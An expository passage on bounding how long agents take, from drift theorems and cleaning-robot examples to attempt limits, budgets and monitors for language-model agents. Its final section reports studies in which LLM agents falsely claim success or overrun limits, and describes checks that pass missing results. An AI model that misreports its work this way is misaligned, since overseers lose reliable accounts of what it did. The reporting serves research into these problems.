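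Winikoff considers proof necessary in general but worries about what it leaves out. He cites Donald MacKenzie's study of about 1,100 deaths related to computer failures up to 1992, which attributed no more than 3% to software errors and more than 90% to faulty interaction between people and computers. These figures are old and concern deaths rather than delays, but people can easily invalidate a time limit too, for example by leaving a chair in a doorway.

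Regulators have little written guidance on what evidence to demand. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* that most existing standards barely mention autonomy or uncertainty, and that certification is a legal rather than scientific judgement. Winikoff recommends matching the evidence to the risk.

A proof of a time limit is most useful when it depends on a few assumptions that the owner can measure. One assumption behind the 295-second limit for the robot on the 2×2 floor is that it never needs more than 3 seconds per unit of distance. By timing 299 typical trips, the owner could find, with 95% confidence, a time within which at least 99% of such trips finish, but she could not establish that every trip takes at most 3 seconds per unit. Winikoff mentions a proposal by John Rushby to keep checking a proof's assumptions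 while a system is in use. A robot that checked its speed this way could warn its owner as soon as a trip on a wet floor took 4 seconds per unit, well before the 295 seconds had passed.

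## Time bounds that hold with a stated probability

A hard limit on the cleaning robot's running time assumes that its parts always work. If its gripper sometimes slips, it could slip any number of times in a row, so no maximum exists. But an owner who knows how likely a slip is can calculate the robot's average completion time, or a time within which it finishes with 99.9% probability. Because these figures come from a model rather than a sample of runs, they account for runs too rare to appear in her tests, but they are accurate only if the model's probabilities are.

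### Progress on average

A progress measure gives a maximum number of steps if every step lowers it by at least a fixed amount. If the steps lower it only on average, it still gives a bound on the mean. Suppose a measure X never goes below zero and falls by at least e on average at every step, whatever has happened before. Then the expected number of steps until X reaches zero is at most

X₀/e

where X₀ is the starting value. This result is called the additive drift theorem. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), He and Yao derived it in 2001 from a deeper result that Hajek published in 1982.

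The proof adds up the average falls. Let T be the number of steps a run takes, and P(T > t) the probability that it is still unfinished after t steps. Only unfinished runs take another step, so that step lowers the average of X over all runs by at least e × P(T > t). After n steps, the average of X is therefore at most

X₀ − e × [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)]

The average can't be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most X₀/e, however large n is. As n grows, this sum approaches the expected number of steps, because a run of T steps counts once in each of the first T terms. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) shows that X only has to fall by e on average over all runs that are unfinished at the time, which is a slightly weaker condition.

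For the robot that carries one unit on the 2×2 floor, the improved measure started at 14.5, and every action other than a move lowered it by at least 1/2. Suppose each pick succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed pick changes neither the floor nor the map. A pick then lowers the measure by 0.4 on average, so the expected number of actions other than moves is at most 14.5/0.4, or about 36, compared with at most 29 for a robot with a perfect gripper. The true mean on the dirtiest floor is 32, because the robot has to pick up 12 units and each takes 1.25 attempts on average.

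The measure may rise at times. The robot that cleared 20 units of rubbish an hour while people dropped 15 needed 12 hours to clear a floor with 60 units. If people drop litter at random but at the same average rate, the mean time is still 12 hours, though some runs take much longer.

*First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift* (2018) shows that the theorem can fail if the measure can go below zero. For example, a measure may start at 1 and, in each step, either drop to −99 with probability 0.01 or stay at 1. It falls by 1 per step on average, so the formula gives a mean of one step, but the true mean is 100 steps.

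The owner can turn a mean into a deadline because at most half of all runs take twice the mean or longer. The robot with the unreliable gripper therefore has at least a 50% chance of finishing within 73 actions. If it hasn't finished by then, its measure is no higher than at the start, so it has at least a 50% chance of finishing within the next 73. After ten rounds, or 730 actions, the chance that it is still working is below 0.1%.

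This is a very cautious figure. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways the gripper can fail shows that 40 actions are enough in 99.9% of runs. *Intuitive Analyses via Drift Theory* (2018) mentions concentration bounds, which are general results that limit how far completion times stray from their mean.

### Cleaning at random

Even a robot without a map or a plan can have a bound on its mean completion time. Suppose it moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell at every step, and its floor is a corridor of n cells that forms a closed loop. The cells it has visited always form one continuous stretch. When it has just reached its k-th cell, it stands at one end of this stretch, and it takes k steps on average to leave the stretch at either end. The expected number of steps to visit every cell is therefore

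1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

On a loop of 100 cells, the random robot takes 4,950 steps on average to visit every cell. A robot that always drove in the same direction would need 99. The four cells of the 2×2 floor also form a loop, so the random robot visits them all in 6 steps on average.

In 1979, Aleliunas and colleagues proved a bound for floors of any shape. If a floor has n cells and m pairs of neighbouring cells, and the robot can reach every cell, it visits them all in at most 2m(n − 1) steps on average. A 10×10 floor has 180 such pairs, so the bound is 35,640 steps, compared with at most 117 for SmartDFS. The bound is far too high for an open room because it must also hold for the floor plans that take longest to cover.

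The expected number of remaining steps is a suitable measure for the drift theorem here, since it falls by exactly 1 on average with every step. Every agent with a finite mean completion time has such a measure, but someone has to calculate it. The number of unvisited cells is not suitable, because when the robot is in the middle of the stretch it has already visited, it can't reach a new cell in its next step, so the average fall is zero.

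A robot without a map also can't tell when it has visited every cell, so its owner has to decide how long to leave it running. On the loop of 100 cells, it has at least a 50% chance of finishing within any stretch of 9,900 steps, wherever it is when the stretch begins. Ten stretches in a row, or 99,000 steps, give it at least a 99.9% chance of finishing.

### Repeated attempts and shared causes

Suppose a robot tries to get through a crowded doorway, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.3, whatever happened before. The measure is 1 until the robot gets through and 0 afterwards. Each attempt lowers it by at least 0.3 on average, so the mean number of attempts is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The probability that the first 20 attempts all fail is at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so the robot gets through within 20 attempts with probability above 99.9%.

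*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to a language model paired with a program that verifies the software it writes. The work has four stages, from writing the code to completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model repeats the stage after a failure. Completing all four stages takes 4/δ attempts on average, or 13.3 if δ is 0.3.

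The formula gives an average number of attempts, though Dantas and colleagues call it a "worst-case ceiling" for planning. With δ = 0.3, the average is 13.3 attempts, but about 42% of runs take longer, and an owner who wants 99.9% certainty has to allow 39. Dantas and colleagues tested the formula in more than 90,000 simulated trials and found close agreement. The simulations assumed independent attempts with a fixed probability of success, so they don't show whether a real language model behaves this way.

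Retrying also requires knowing that an attempt has failed. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that if a perfect check follows every step, a task of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, takes n/(1 − ε) model calls on average. For 100 steps and ε = 0.3, that is about 143 calls. Without any check, the agent has to repeat each step and compare the answers. On the tasks that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the number of repetitions per step then has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

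All these figures depend on the words "whatever happened before". Suppose instead that someone locks the door on 40% of days, and that half of all attempts succeed on the other days. Over many days, 30% of first attempts succeed, as in the first example. But repeated attempts on the same day are much less useful:

| Attempts | Chance of no success, if every attempt has a 30% chance | Chance of no success, if the door is locked on 40% of days |
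|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 40.0% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the door is locked. The next attempt has a 21% chance of success after one failure, but only about 2% after five. The chance of success has no positive lower bound that holds for every attempt, so the drift theorem doesn't apply, and the mean number of attempts is infinite. A language model that misunderstands a task in the same way on every attempt has the same problem.

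Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring the success rate during operation and responding if it drops, for example by clearing the model's context. Clearing the context may help if earlier failed attempts mislead the model, but it doesn't help if the task is impossible.

### Calculating times and deadlines from a model

Many agents can choose between actions with uncertain results. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the best policy and either its expected time or its probability of reaching the goal.

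If t(s, a) is the expected duration of action a in state s, the shortest expected time V(s) to the goal satisfies

V(s) = min over a of [t(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V is zero at the goal. The model checker can start with rough values and repeatedly apply the equation to every state until the values settle. This works if the agent can reach the goal with certainty. Otherwise, the model checker also has to account for the probability of failure.

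For a deadline, the state also has to include the time left. The program then looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal before that time runs out. This makes the model larger and can change which policy is chosen. Suppose one route to the bin takes 30 seconds with probability 0.8 and 150 seconds otherwise, when there is a crowd, and another always takes 60. The first has the shorter expected time, 54 seconds. For a deadline of 60 seconds, the second is better because it always meets it, while the first misses it in 20% of runs.

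### A service robot in an office

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to robots that work among people. Its model divides a building into connected locations. The expected travel time along each connection and the probability of each outcome depend on the time of day. In one example, a robot reaches the next location with probability 0.7, ends up at a different one with probability 0.2, and gets stuck until a person helps it with probability 0.1. The attempt takes 8.5 seconds on average. At lunchtime, when the area is more crowded, the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4 and the expected time to 12 seconds.

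Closed doors can make part of a task impossible, so the planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task. Among policies that tie on this probability, it chooses those that complete as much of the task as possible if something goes wrong. It breaks any remaining ties by shortest expected time. Lacerda and colleagues point out that minimising time alone could lead a robot to make its task impossible as soon as it can, because that ends the run.

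They tested the planner on a simulated floor with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them without entering a location it should keep clear, for example because of a fire exit. The direct route had a 20% chance of taking it there, so the best policy took a detour. Each door was open with probability 0.9, so the chance of visiting all three rooms was 0.9³ = 72.9%. The expected time was 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 for successful runs and 14.58 for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because a closed door leaves the robot with less to do. An owner who compared policies only by overall expected time might therefore choose one that fails more often.

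Lacerda and colleagues chose these probabilities for the simulation and based the travel times on rough distances and a constant speed. For a robot in use, their framework can estimate both from a record of how long each earlier trip took and whether it succeeded. These estimates may be imprecise. If the robot had found doors open in 18 of 20 independent checks, a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a door is open would run from about 0.68 to 0.99. The chance of visiting all three rooms could then be from 32% to 96%.

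The calculation also treats the doors as independent. If a caretaker locked all of them together on one day in ten, each would still be open with probability 0.9. But the robot would have a 90% chance of visiting all three rooms and a 10% chance of visiting none, instead of 72.9% and 0.1%.

The model does account for a shared cause when the robot returns to the same door. In the model, a door that the robot has found closed stays closed for the rest of the task, so the policy doesn't rely on repeated attempts. This may be too pessimistic if somebody opens the door a minute later, but it prevents the robot from trying the same door forever. The model also uses the probabilities for a single time of day throughout a plan, so they may be wrong for a task that runs into the lunch hour.

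Robots with this software worked for more than eight months in total, in places such as offices and a care home. In one building of more than 2,000 square metres, a robot carried objects between people. The model for this task had 10,976 states, and the whole planning process took less than seven seconds. Larger buildings could be a problem, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of doors. Lacerda and colleagues do not compare the predicted times with the real robot's times, so the deployments show that the method is practical but not how accurate its time guarantees are.

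The guarantees in this study are for expected times. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2017), in *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, had already developed a method that gives a probability of completing a task by a deadline. A conference poster about the later study, by Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, lists models with uncertain probabilities as future work.

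### Search times without a stable average

*Drift Analysis* (2017) warns that an expected time can mislead. If a program takes one minute in 99.9% of runs and 10,000 minutes in the rest, its mean is about 11 minutes, although no run takes close to that time.

In the late 1990s, Gomes and colleagues found that search programs that make random choices can have extremely variable, or heavy-tailed, running times. They ran such programs many times on the same problem, such as completing a partly filled grid so that each symbol occurs once in each row and column. Many runs ended almost immediately, but a few went on so long that the average kept jumping as they added more runs.

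An example shows why the average doesn't settle. Suppose a timetable program takes 1 minute with probability 1/2, 2 minutes with probability 1/4, 4 minutes with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible length adds half a minute to the mean, and there are infinitely many, so the mean is infinite. In a sample of 1,000 runs, there is an 11% chance that at least one takes 8,192 minutes or more. That run alone would raise the sample average by more than 8 minutes. A real search has a finite number of options, so its mean is finite, but a sample of runs may not estimate it usefully.

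Restarting the program solves this problem. If the owner stops every run after one minute and starts again with new random choices, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the mean total time is two minutes. The program then has a 99.9% chance of finishing within ten minutes, while without restarts it would still be running at that point in about 6% of cases. In general, if a run finishes within c minutes with probability F, restarting it every c minutes gives a mean total time of at most c/F minutes.

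The best choice of c depends on the distribution, which the owner may not know. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that she can then use time limits in the pattern

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

If the best fixed limit gives a mean of ℓ steps, the mean for this sequence grows at most in proportion to ℓ × log ℓ. There is also a proof that no other sequence can guarantee a substantially better mean without information about the distribution.

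Restarts only help if the delay comes from unlucky random choices. If every run takes exactly ten minutes, a program restarted every nine minutes never finishes, although the increasing limits in the sequence would eventually allow a full run. If no valid timetable exists, new random choices can't produce one. Restarting is also less useful for physical work, because a cleaning robot can easily abandon a bad plan but can't undo the driving it has already done.

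### Agents built on language models

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply the drift theorem to agents built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. A harness is the software that calls such a model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides when to stop. The measure represents the remaining work, and the model and harness together must also stay within safe limits throughout. Zhong and Zhu note that the bound is useful only if somebody can justify both the measure and its average fall for the particular model and harness.

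An agent can stay within safe limits by waiting forever, so safety doesn't guarantee that it will finish its task. Zhong and Zhu demonstrated the difference with 30 tasks, each of which required two, four or six changes to stored data. Only one of two servers could accept a change at any moment. The first attempt at a change sometimes had no effect, even though the server returned the same confirmation as for a success. A second attempt always worked, so a harness that could see which server to use and check each result needed at most 2L attempts for L changes.

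The researchers ran 450 episodes with models from three families. In 428 of them, the model proposed only valid steps, and the harness completed all 428 within the limit. It needed 1,795 attempts for 1,710 changes, or 1.05 per change. If retries could also fail, each with a probability of at most 5% regardless of earlier outcomes, the mean would still be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05 attempts per change, but the number of attempts would have no maximum.

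When Zhong and Zhu hid which server was in use, the harness could not choose one safely, so it waited every time and completed none of the 428 episodes. In another version, the harness could identify the right server but could not check whether a change had taken effect. It completed 410 episodes but could not confirm that any of them was complete.

When the assumptions behind a guarantee may fail, Zhong and Zhu add up the probabilities of failure at each step. If the probability of failure is at most 0.1% at each step, whatever happened before, the chance that the agent leaves its safe limits within 100 steps is at most 10%. This holds even if the failures are not independent. Over 2,000 steps, the sum is 200%, so the bound provides no information.

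Zhong and Zhu warn that these probabilities need independent justification and must not be "a frequency copied from one finite experiment". In their own experiment, which used 30 tasks 15 times each, the model made an invalid proposal in 22 of the 450 episodes, or 4.9%. An owner who used 4.9% as the failure rate for her own agent would be assuming that its tasks resemble those 30, and would be leaving out any kind of failure that the experiment did not include. Zhong and Zhu treat such an omission as an error in the specification, which contains no probability for that failure.

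## Deadlines and budgets imposed from outside the agent

An owner who can neither prove nor measure how long an agent takes can still set a limit and stop the agent when it reaches that limit. This works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do. But the limit only bounds how long the agent runs, not how long the task takes to finish, so the agent may stop with its work unfinished.

On the dirtiest 2×2 floor, the cleaning robot with a capacity of one may need up to 198 seconds: 78 for driving, 116 for its other actions and 4 for its decisions. A 120-second timer ensures that the robot stops by then, but the floor may still be dirty. Similarly, Zhong and Zhu's harness could not determine which server to use, and a timer would have ended its waiting without completing any of its tasks.

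The owner also has to decide how the robot should stop. If it just halts when time runs out, it may still be holding rubbish. A pick takes up to 4 seconds, the drive to the bin up to 6 and the drop up to 4, and the decisions in between take less than half a second. So if the robot starts no new pick after 105 seconds, it can deliver everything it has collected within the two minutes.

A timer is also useful alongside a proof. If the robot is still running after the proved limit of 295 seconds, one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

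### Separating planning from reactions

In the early 1990s, David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin designed CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, for agents that need to plan at length but also react quickly. One part of the system makes plans and has no time limit. Each plan consists of simple reactions, which test for a condition and carry out an action if it holds. Every reaction has a known maximum running time and a maximum interval between runs.

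A scheduler checks whether the processor can run all the reactions often enough. If it can, a separate part of the system runs them in a fixed cycle while the planner works on the next plan. If it can't, the planner has to change the plan, for example by leaving out a less important reaction.

A cleaning robot moving at half a metre per second near a staircase travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so checking for the edge at that interval can detect it in time if the sensor has enough range. The check keeps running even if the planner takes an hour to find the best route, so the robot won't fall down the stairs, but the floor may not get cleaned during that hour.

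### Interrupting a computation

Some programs have a usable answer whenever their owner stops them. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called these anytime algorithms in 1988. A route planner of this kind might start with any route that visits every cell, keep looking for shorter ones, and return the best route so far when stopped.

A contract algorithm has to know in advance how much time it will get. For example, a planner might use half its time to divide the floor into areas and the other half to find a route through each. If its owner stops it early, it may have no complete route.

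Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with twice as much time in each run as in the one before, turns it into an anytime algorithm. The owner keeps the result of the last completed run.

| Run | Time allotted | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 15 s |
| 5 | 16 s | 31 s |

The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes. Just before 15 seconds, the latest result comes from the 4-second run, so the owner has waited 3.75 times as long as that run took. In general, when the last completed run took 2ᵏ seconds, the next one finishes after 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 seconds in total. The ratio is therefore always below

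(2ᵏ⁺² − 1)/2ᵏ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ

If more time never makes the contract algorithm's results worse, then after the first second the owner always has a result at least as good as the algorithm would have produced in a quarter of the elapsed time.

If each run takes b times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a factor that approaches b²/(b − 1). This is smallest at b = 2, where it equals 4. Both b = 1.5 and b = 3 give 4.5. Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues later proved that no sequence of allotments on a single processor can guarantee a factor below 4.

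The factor of 4 applies to time, not quality. A route found in a quarter of the time may be almost as short or much longer. Like restarting a search, the method is less useful for physical work.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask what standard an agent with limited computing power should meet. One candidate is calculative rationality, which requires an agent to eventually return the decision that would have been right when it began deliberating. They point out that a chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

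They propose bounded optimality instead. A program l is bounded-optimal for a machine M and an environment E if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that can run on M

where V measures how well the agent does, including any loss from acting late. The definition compares whole programs because finding the best way to deliberate about each decision would itself take time.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose such a machine has three methods of reading an address (the figures here are invented):

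| Method | Time needed | Addresses read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 s | 60% |
| Medium | 3 s | 80% |
| Thorough | 6 s | 95% |

If every letter reaches the sorting gates after exactly 5 seconds, the machine's best program uses only the medium method. If the arrival time is uncertain, the best program is an anytime algorithm, which runs all three methods in order of accuracy and uses the latest answer when the letter arrives. Suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive after 2, 5 or 12 seconds. The anytime algorithm then sorts 60%, 80% or 95% of letters correctly, depending on the time available, or 78% on average. The medium method alone would average 53% and the thorough one 32%, because they often produce no answer in time.

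Finding the best program is often too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property. A program has this property if, when its machine is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program on sufficiently difficult instances. They construct programs with this property that work under any time constraints. Doubling the time with each run fits the definition because a machine four times as fast makes up for the time this wastes.

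Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee that the agent meets its deadlines. If no program could read an address in time on the given machine, a mail sorter that misses every deadline would still be bounded-optimal.

### Limits on attempts

Many agents built on language models run in a loop in which the model reads the result of each action and chooses the next. This design does not limit the number of rounds. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system fell into a livelock, asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit or stopping rule, and nobody noticed the problem until a $47,000 bill arrived.

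In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) classified 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used this kind of loop, commonly without a formal limit on attempts to recover from failures. However, all eight major agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared offered timeouts and a maximum number of iterations.

Wei proposes a design called Graph Harness, in which the agent has to follow a fixed plan. The plan lists the tasks and which of them must wait for others, without any circles. Each task v has a time limit τᵥ per attempt and a maximum number of retries bᵥ. Finished tasks never reopen, so the whole plan takes at most

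Σ τᵥ × (bᵥ + 1)

plus a limited time for each wait for human approval. For example, an agent may have to change a program, test it, and then write a manual with working examples:

| Task | Time limit per attempt | Attempts allowed | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: change the program | 10 min | 3 | 30 min |
| B: test it | 5 min | 2 | 10 min |
| C: write the manual | 4 min | 2 | 8 min |

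The plan ends within 48 minutes. If a person has up to an hour to approve the change, the limit rises to 108 minutes. The sum excludes pauses between attempts and the harness's computing time, so a real limit would have to be a little higher.

If both attempts at task B fail, the agent stops without a tested program or a manual, and the bound still holds. The system may then request a new plan with its own time limit, so the owner also needs to cap the number of plans to limit the total time. Wei's Graph Harness is a design proposal with no implementation or experiments, so nobody has yet shown how often its plans succeed.

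### When a later failure reopens finished work

A later task often reveals a mistake in an earlier one. While writing the manual, the agent may find that an example crashes the program, so task A isn't really finished. Wei's design doesn't allow the agent to reopen task A within the same plan.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, do allow this. When a task has used up its attempts, it may send the work back to an earlier task. That task and everything that depends on it then start again with a full set of attempts. If the whole run allows at most R such repairs, and task v has mᵥ attempts each time, the total number of attempts is at most

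(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

The three tasks in the example allow 7 attempts in total. With two repairs allowed, the limit is 3 × 7 = 21 attempts. The agent reaches this limit if, in the first run and after each repair, task A succeeds on its third attempt, task B succeeds on its second, and task C fails twice.

The proof uses the number of repairs left and the number of attempts left as a pair in dictionary order, like the measure for the robot with five closed rooms. The example starts at (2, 7). If task A succeeds immediately and task B fails twice, the pair falls to (2, 4). Task B then sends the work back to A, and the pair becomes (1, 7). This pair is lower because the first number has fallen, even though the second has risen.

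The bound can be lower if the owner knows which task each repair sends work back to. If task C only sends work back to B, each repair reopens tasks with 4 attempts in total, so the bound is 7 + 4 + 4 = 15.

The theorem counts attempts and assumes each one ends. With the time limits in the example, 21 attempts take at most 3 × 48 = 144 minutes. This bound holds only if the time limits cover checking as well as work. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software cuts off the agent when its time runs out but never interrupts the check of its result, so a run can exceed its limit by the length of a check.

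The limit on repairs has to apply to the run as a whole. Suppose instead that tasks B and C may each send work back to A once, and that a repair by either of them restores the other's allowance. The following can then happen:

1. Task B fails and sends the work back to A. This uses up B's allowance and restores C's.
2. On the next pass, B succeeds but C fails and sends the work back to A. This uses up C's allowance and restores B's.
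3. Task B fails again, and everything repeats.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the danger of restoring repair allowances with two tasks that repair each other. Neither task ever exceeds its limit of one repair, but the run may never end. If the agent never got its allowances back, there could be at most two repairs, and the limit of 21 attempts would still hold. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own definitions exclude this example, because a task may only send work back to an earlier one.

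The repair count also has to survive a crash. In tests, a version of the software that stored the count only in memory reset it to zero after each restart and kept repairing without limit.

They tested the attempt limit on a single task, with a simple program in place of a language model. The program had to repair between 1 and 16 faulty records, one per attempt, with at most 10 attempts. In all nine tests, it used exactly the predicted number of attempts. With 12 and 16 records, it stopped after 10 attempts with some records still faulty.

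Four more tests covered a rule that stops a run after three attempts without progress. A run that stalled from the start ended after 3 attempts instead of 10. A typical turn of a real agent took a measured 48 seconds, so stopping seven attempts earlier would save nearly six minutes.

These results show that the counters in their own software work, but they don't test the bound for several tasks with repairs or compare the software with other frameworks. Both this paper and Wei's are preprints.

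Bhardwaj and colleagues also report a loop that stayed within its attempt limit but accomplished nothing, using up every attempt on every run because the agent program kept returning empty output.

### What limits do to cost and success

Ye and Tan measured how limits affect language-model agents. In their main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem once with limits and once with fewer restrictions.

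| | With limits | With fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 | none |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The limits reduced average token use by 90%. The agents solved 37 problems with limits and 42 without. This difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to show that the limits do no harm.

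The token budget probably had little direct effect, since the average run with limits used only 7% of it. The lower maximum number of rounds more likely caused the savings, and the agents also received updates on how much they had used. Much of the difference in the average comes from a few runs that used far more tokens than the rest. Without a token budget, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the mean.

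A second experiment used 50 logic puzzles and three time limits:

| Time limit | Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | none | 70% | 26% |
| 60 s | low | 76% | 14% |
| 90 s | medium | 86% | 10% |

With the shortest limit, nearly all the failures were timeouts. But the limit and the reasoning effort changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

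Ye and Tan report an average time of 6.9 seconds for the shortest limit. This figure apparently excludes runs that timed out, because the 26% of runs that timed out at 30 seconds would alone bring the average to at least 7.8 seconds. An owner who planned with 6.9 seconds would overlook the slowest quarter of runs.

An agent can also exceed its token limit. The harness gets a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but not shorten the current one. In one of Ye and Tan's runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. If no call can use more than 20,000 tokens, an agent with a budget of 40,000 uses less than 60,000. To keep the total within 40,000, the harness must refuse new calls once fewer than 20,000 tokens remain.

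An agent can also overrun a time limit if the harness checks the clock only between actions. If the limit is ten minutes and an eight-minute action starts just before then, the action finishes almost eight minutes late. The owner needs a separate time limit for each action, and the harness must be able to stop an action while it is running.

### Seeing that a deadline has passed

A harness can also enforce limits on particular steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions against rules in temporal logic. For example, a rule may require an agent that issues a refund to send the customer a confirmation.

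The table shows what a monitor can conclude if the agent issues a refund and then does other things. "Pending" means the agent can still meet the rule.

| Agent's action | Confirm eventually | Confirm within three actions | Confirm in the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | pending | pending | pending |
| Look up an order | pending | pending | missed |
| Write a note | pending | pending | missed |
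| Look up another order | pending | missed | missed |
| Any number of further actions | pending | missed | missed |

The rule that the agent must "eventually" send a confirmation is a liveness property, so it stays pending however long the agent continues. ContrAgent can only decide whether the agent broke the rule when the session ends. It then reminds the agent of the missing confirmation, and the monitor records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. Without a limit on its length, the session might never end, so a limit makes it possible to check even an "eventually" rule.

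The rule about the next action doesn't have this problem. ContrAgent tells the agent which action to take next and rejects any other. The rule with three actions extends the same idea.

These rules count actions, not seconds. If the language model stops responding after the refund, there is no next action to reject, and the confirmation could remain pending all night, so the owner still needs a timer to detect the stall. The monitor adds little delay. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.16 milliseconds per call in one of their tests.

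### Agents that stop too early or too late

All these limits deal with agents that run too long, but an agent can also stop too early because it wrongly reports that it has finished.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agent saw only what was in front of it and received no signal when an action succeeded. Each task had a limit of between 5 and 40 steps, and the agent had to end with a report on the result. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it also reported this correctly.

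Two models achieved the goal about equally often but differed by 19.7 percentage points once the report had to be correct as well:

| Model | Goal achieved | Achieved and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |

Most of this gap comes from stopping too late. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it kept going, mostly moving around, until it ran out of steps. A longer limit would only have prolonged these runs. When models correctly reported success, they usually did so within two steps of achieving the goal.

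Other models stopped too early. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its runs with a false report of success, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.9%. Across ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of false reports came when the agent had made no progress. The researchers can't tell whether the models misjudged the situation or used the report just to end the run. Newer models may do better, and a real robot would usually get more feedback than these agents did.

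More feedback did not solve the problem for every model. When the researchers told the agents whether something blocked their path or an object was too far away, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's runs with false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average run grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps. But the share of tasks that it completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

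An independent check can help with both kinds of error. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, a separate program that the agent can't change examines the result after each attempt. The agent's report has no influence on whether the task counts as finished. The task ends immediately if the result passes; otherwise the agent has to try again, up to its limit.

This only works if the check is good. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for faults in the checks they had written for their own agent tasks and found 47 that could pass when the result was missing. The cleaning robot could have the same problem, because a check that only looks for cells marked dirty on its map would accept a map with no cells.

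After the researchers repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. But they wrongly accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways.

Checking is harder for physical tasks. Chen and colleagues could compare every report with the simulator's record of the room, but a real home has no such record. A person or a separate camera has to check the floor, and the owner must include that time in the limit.
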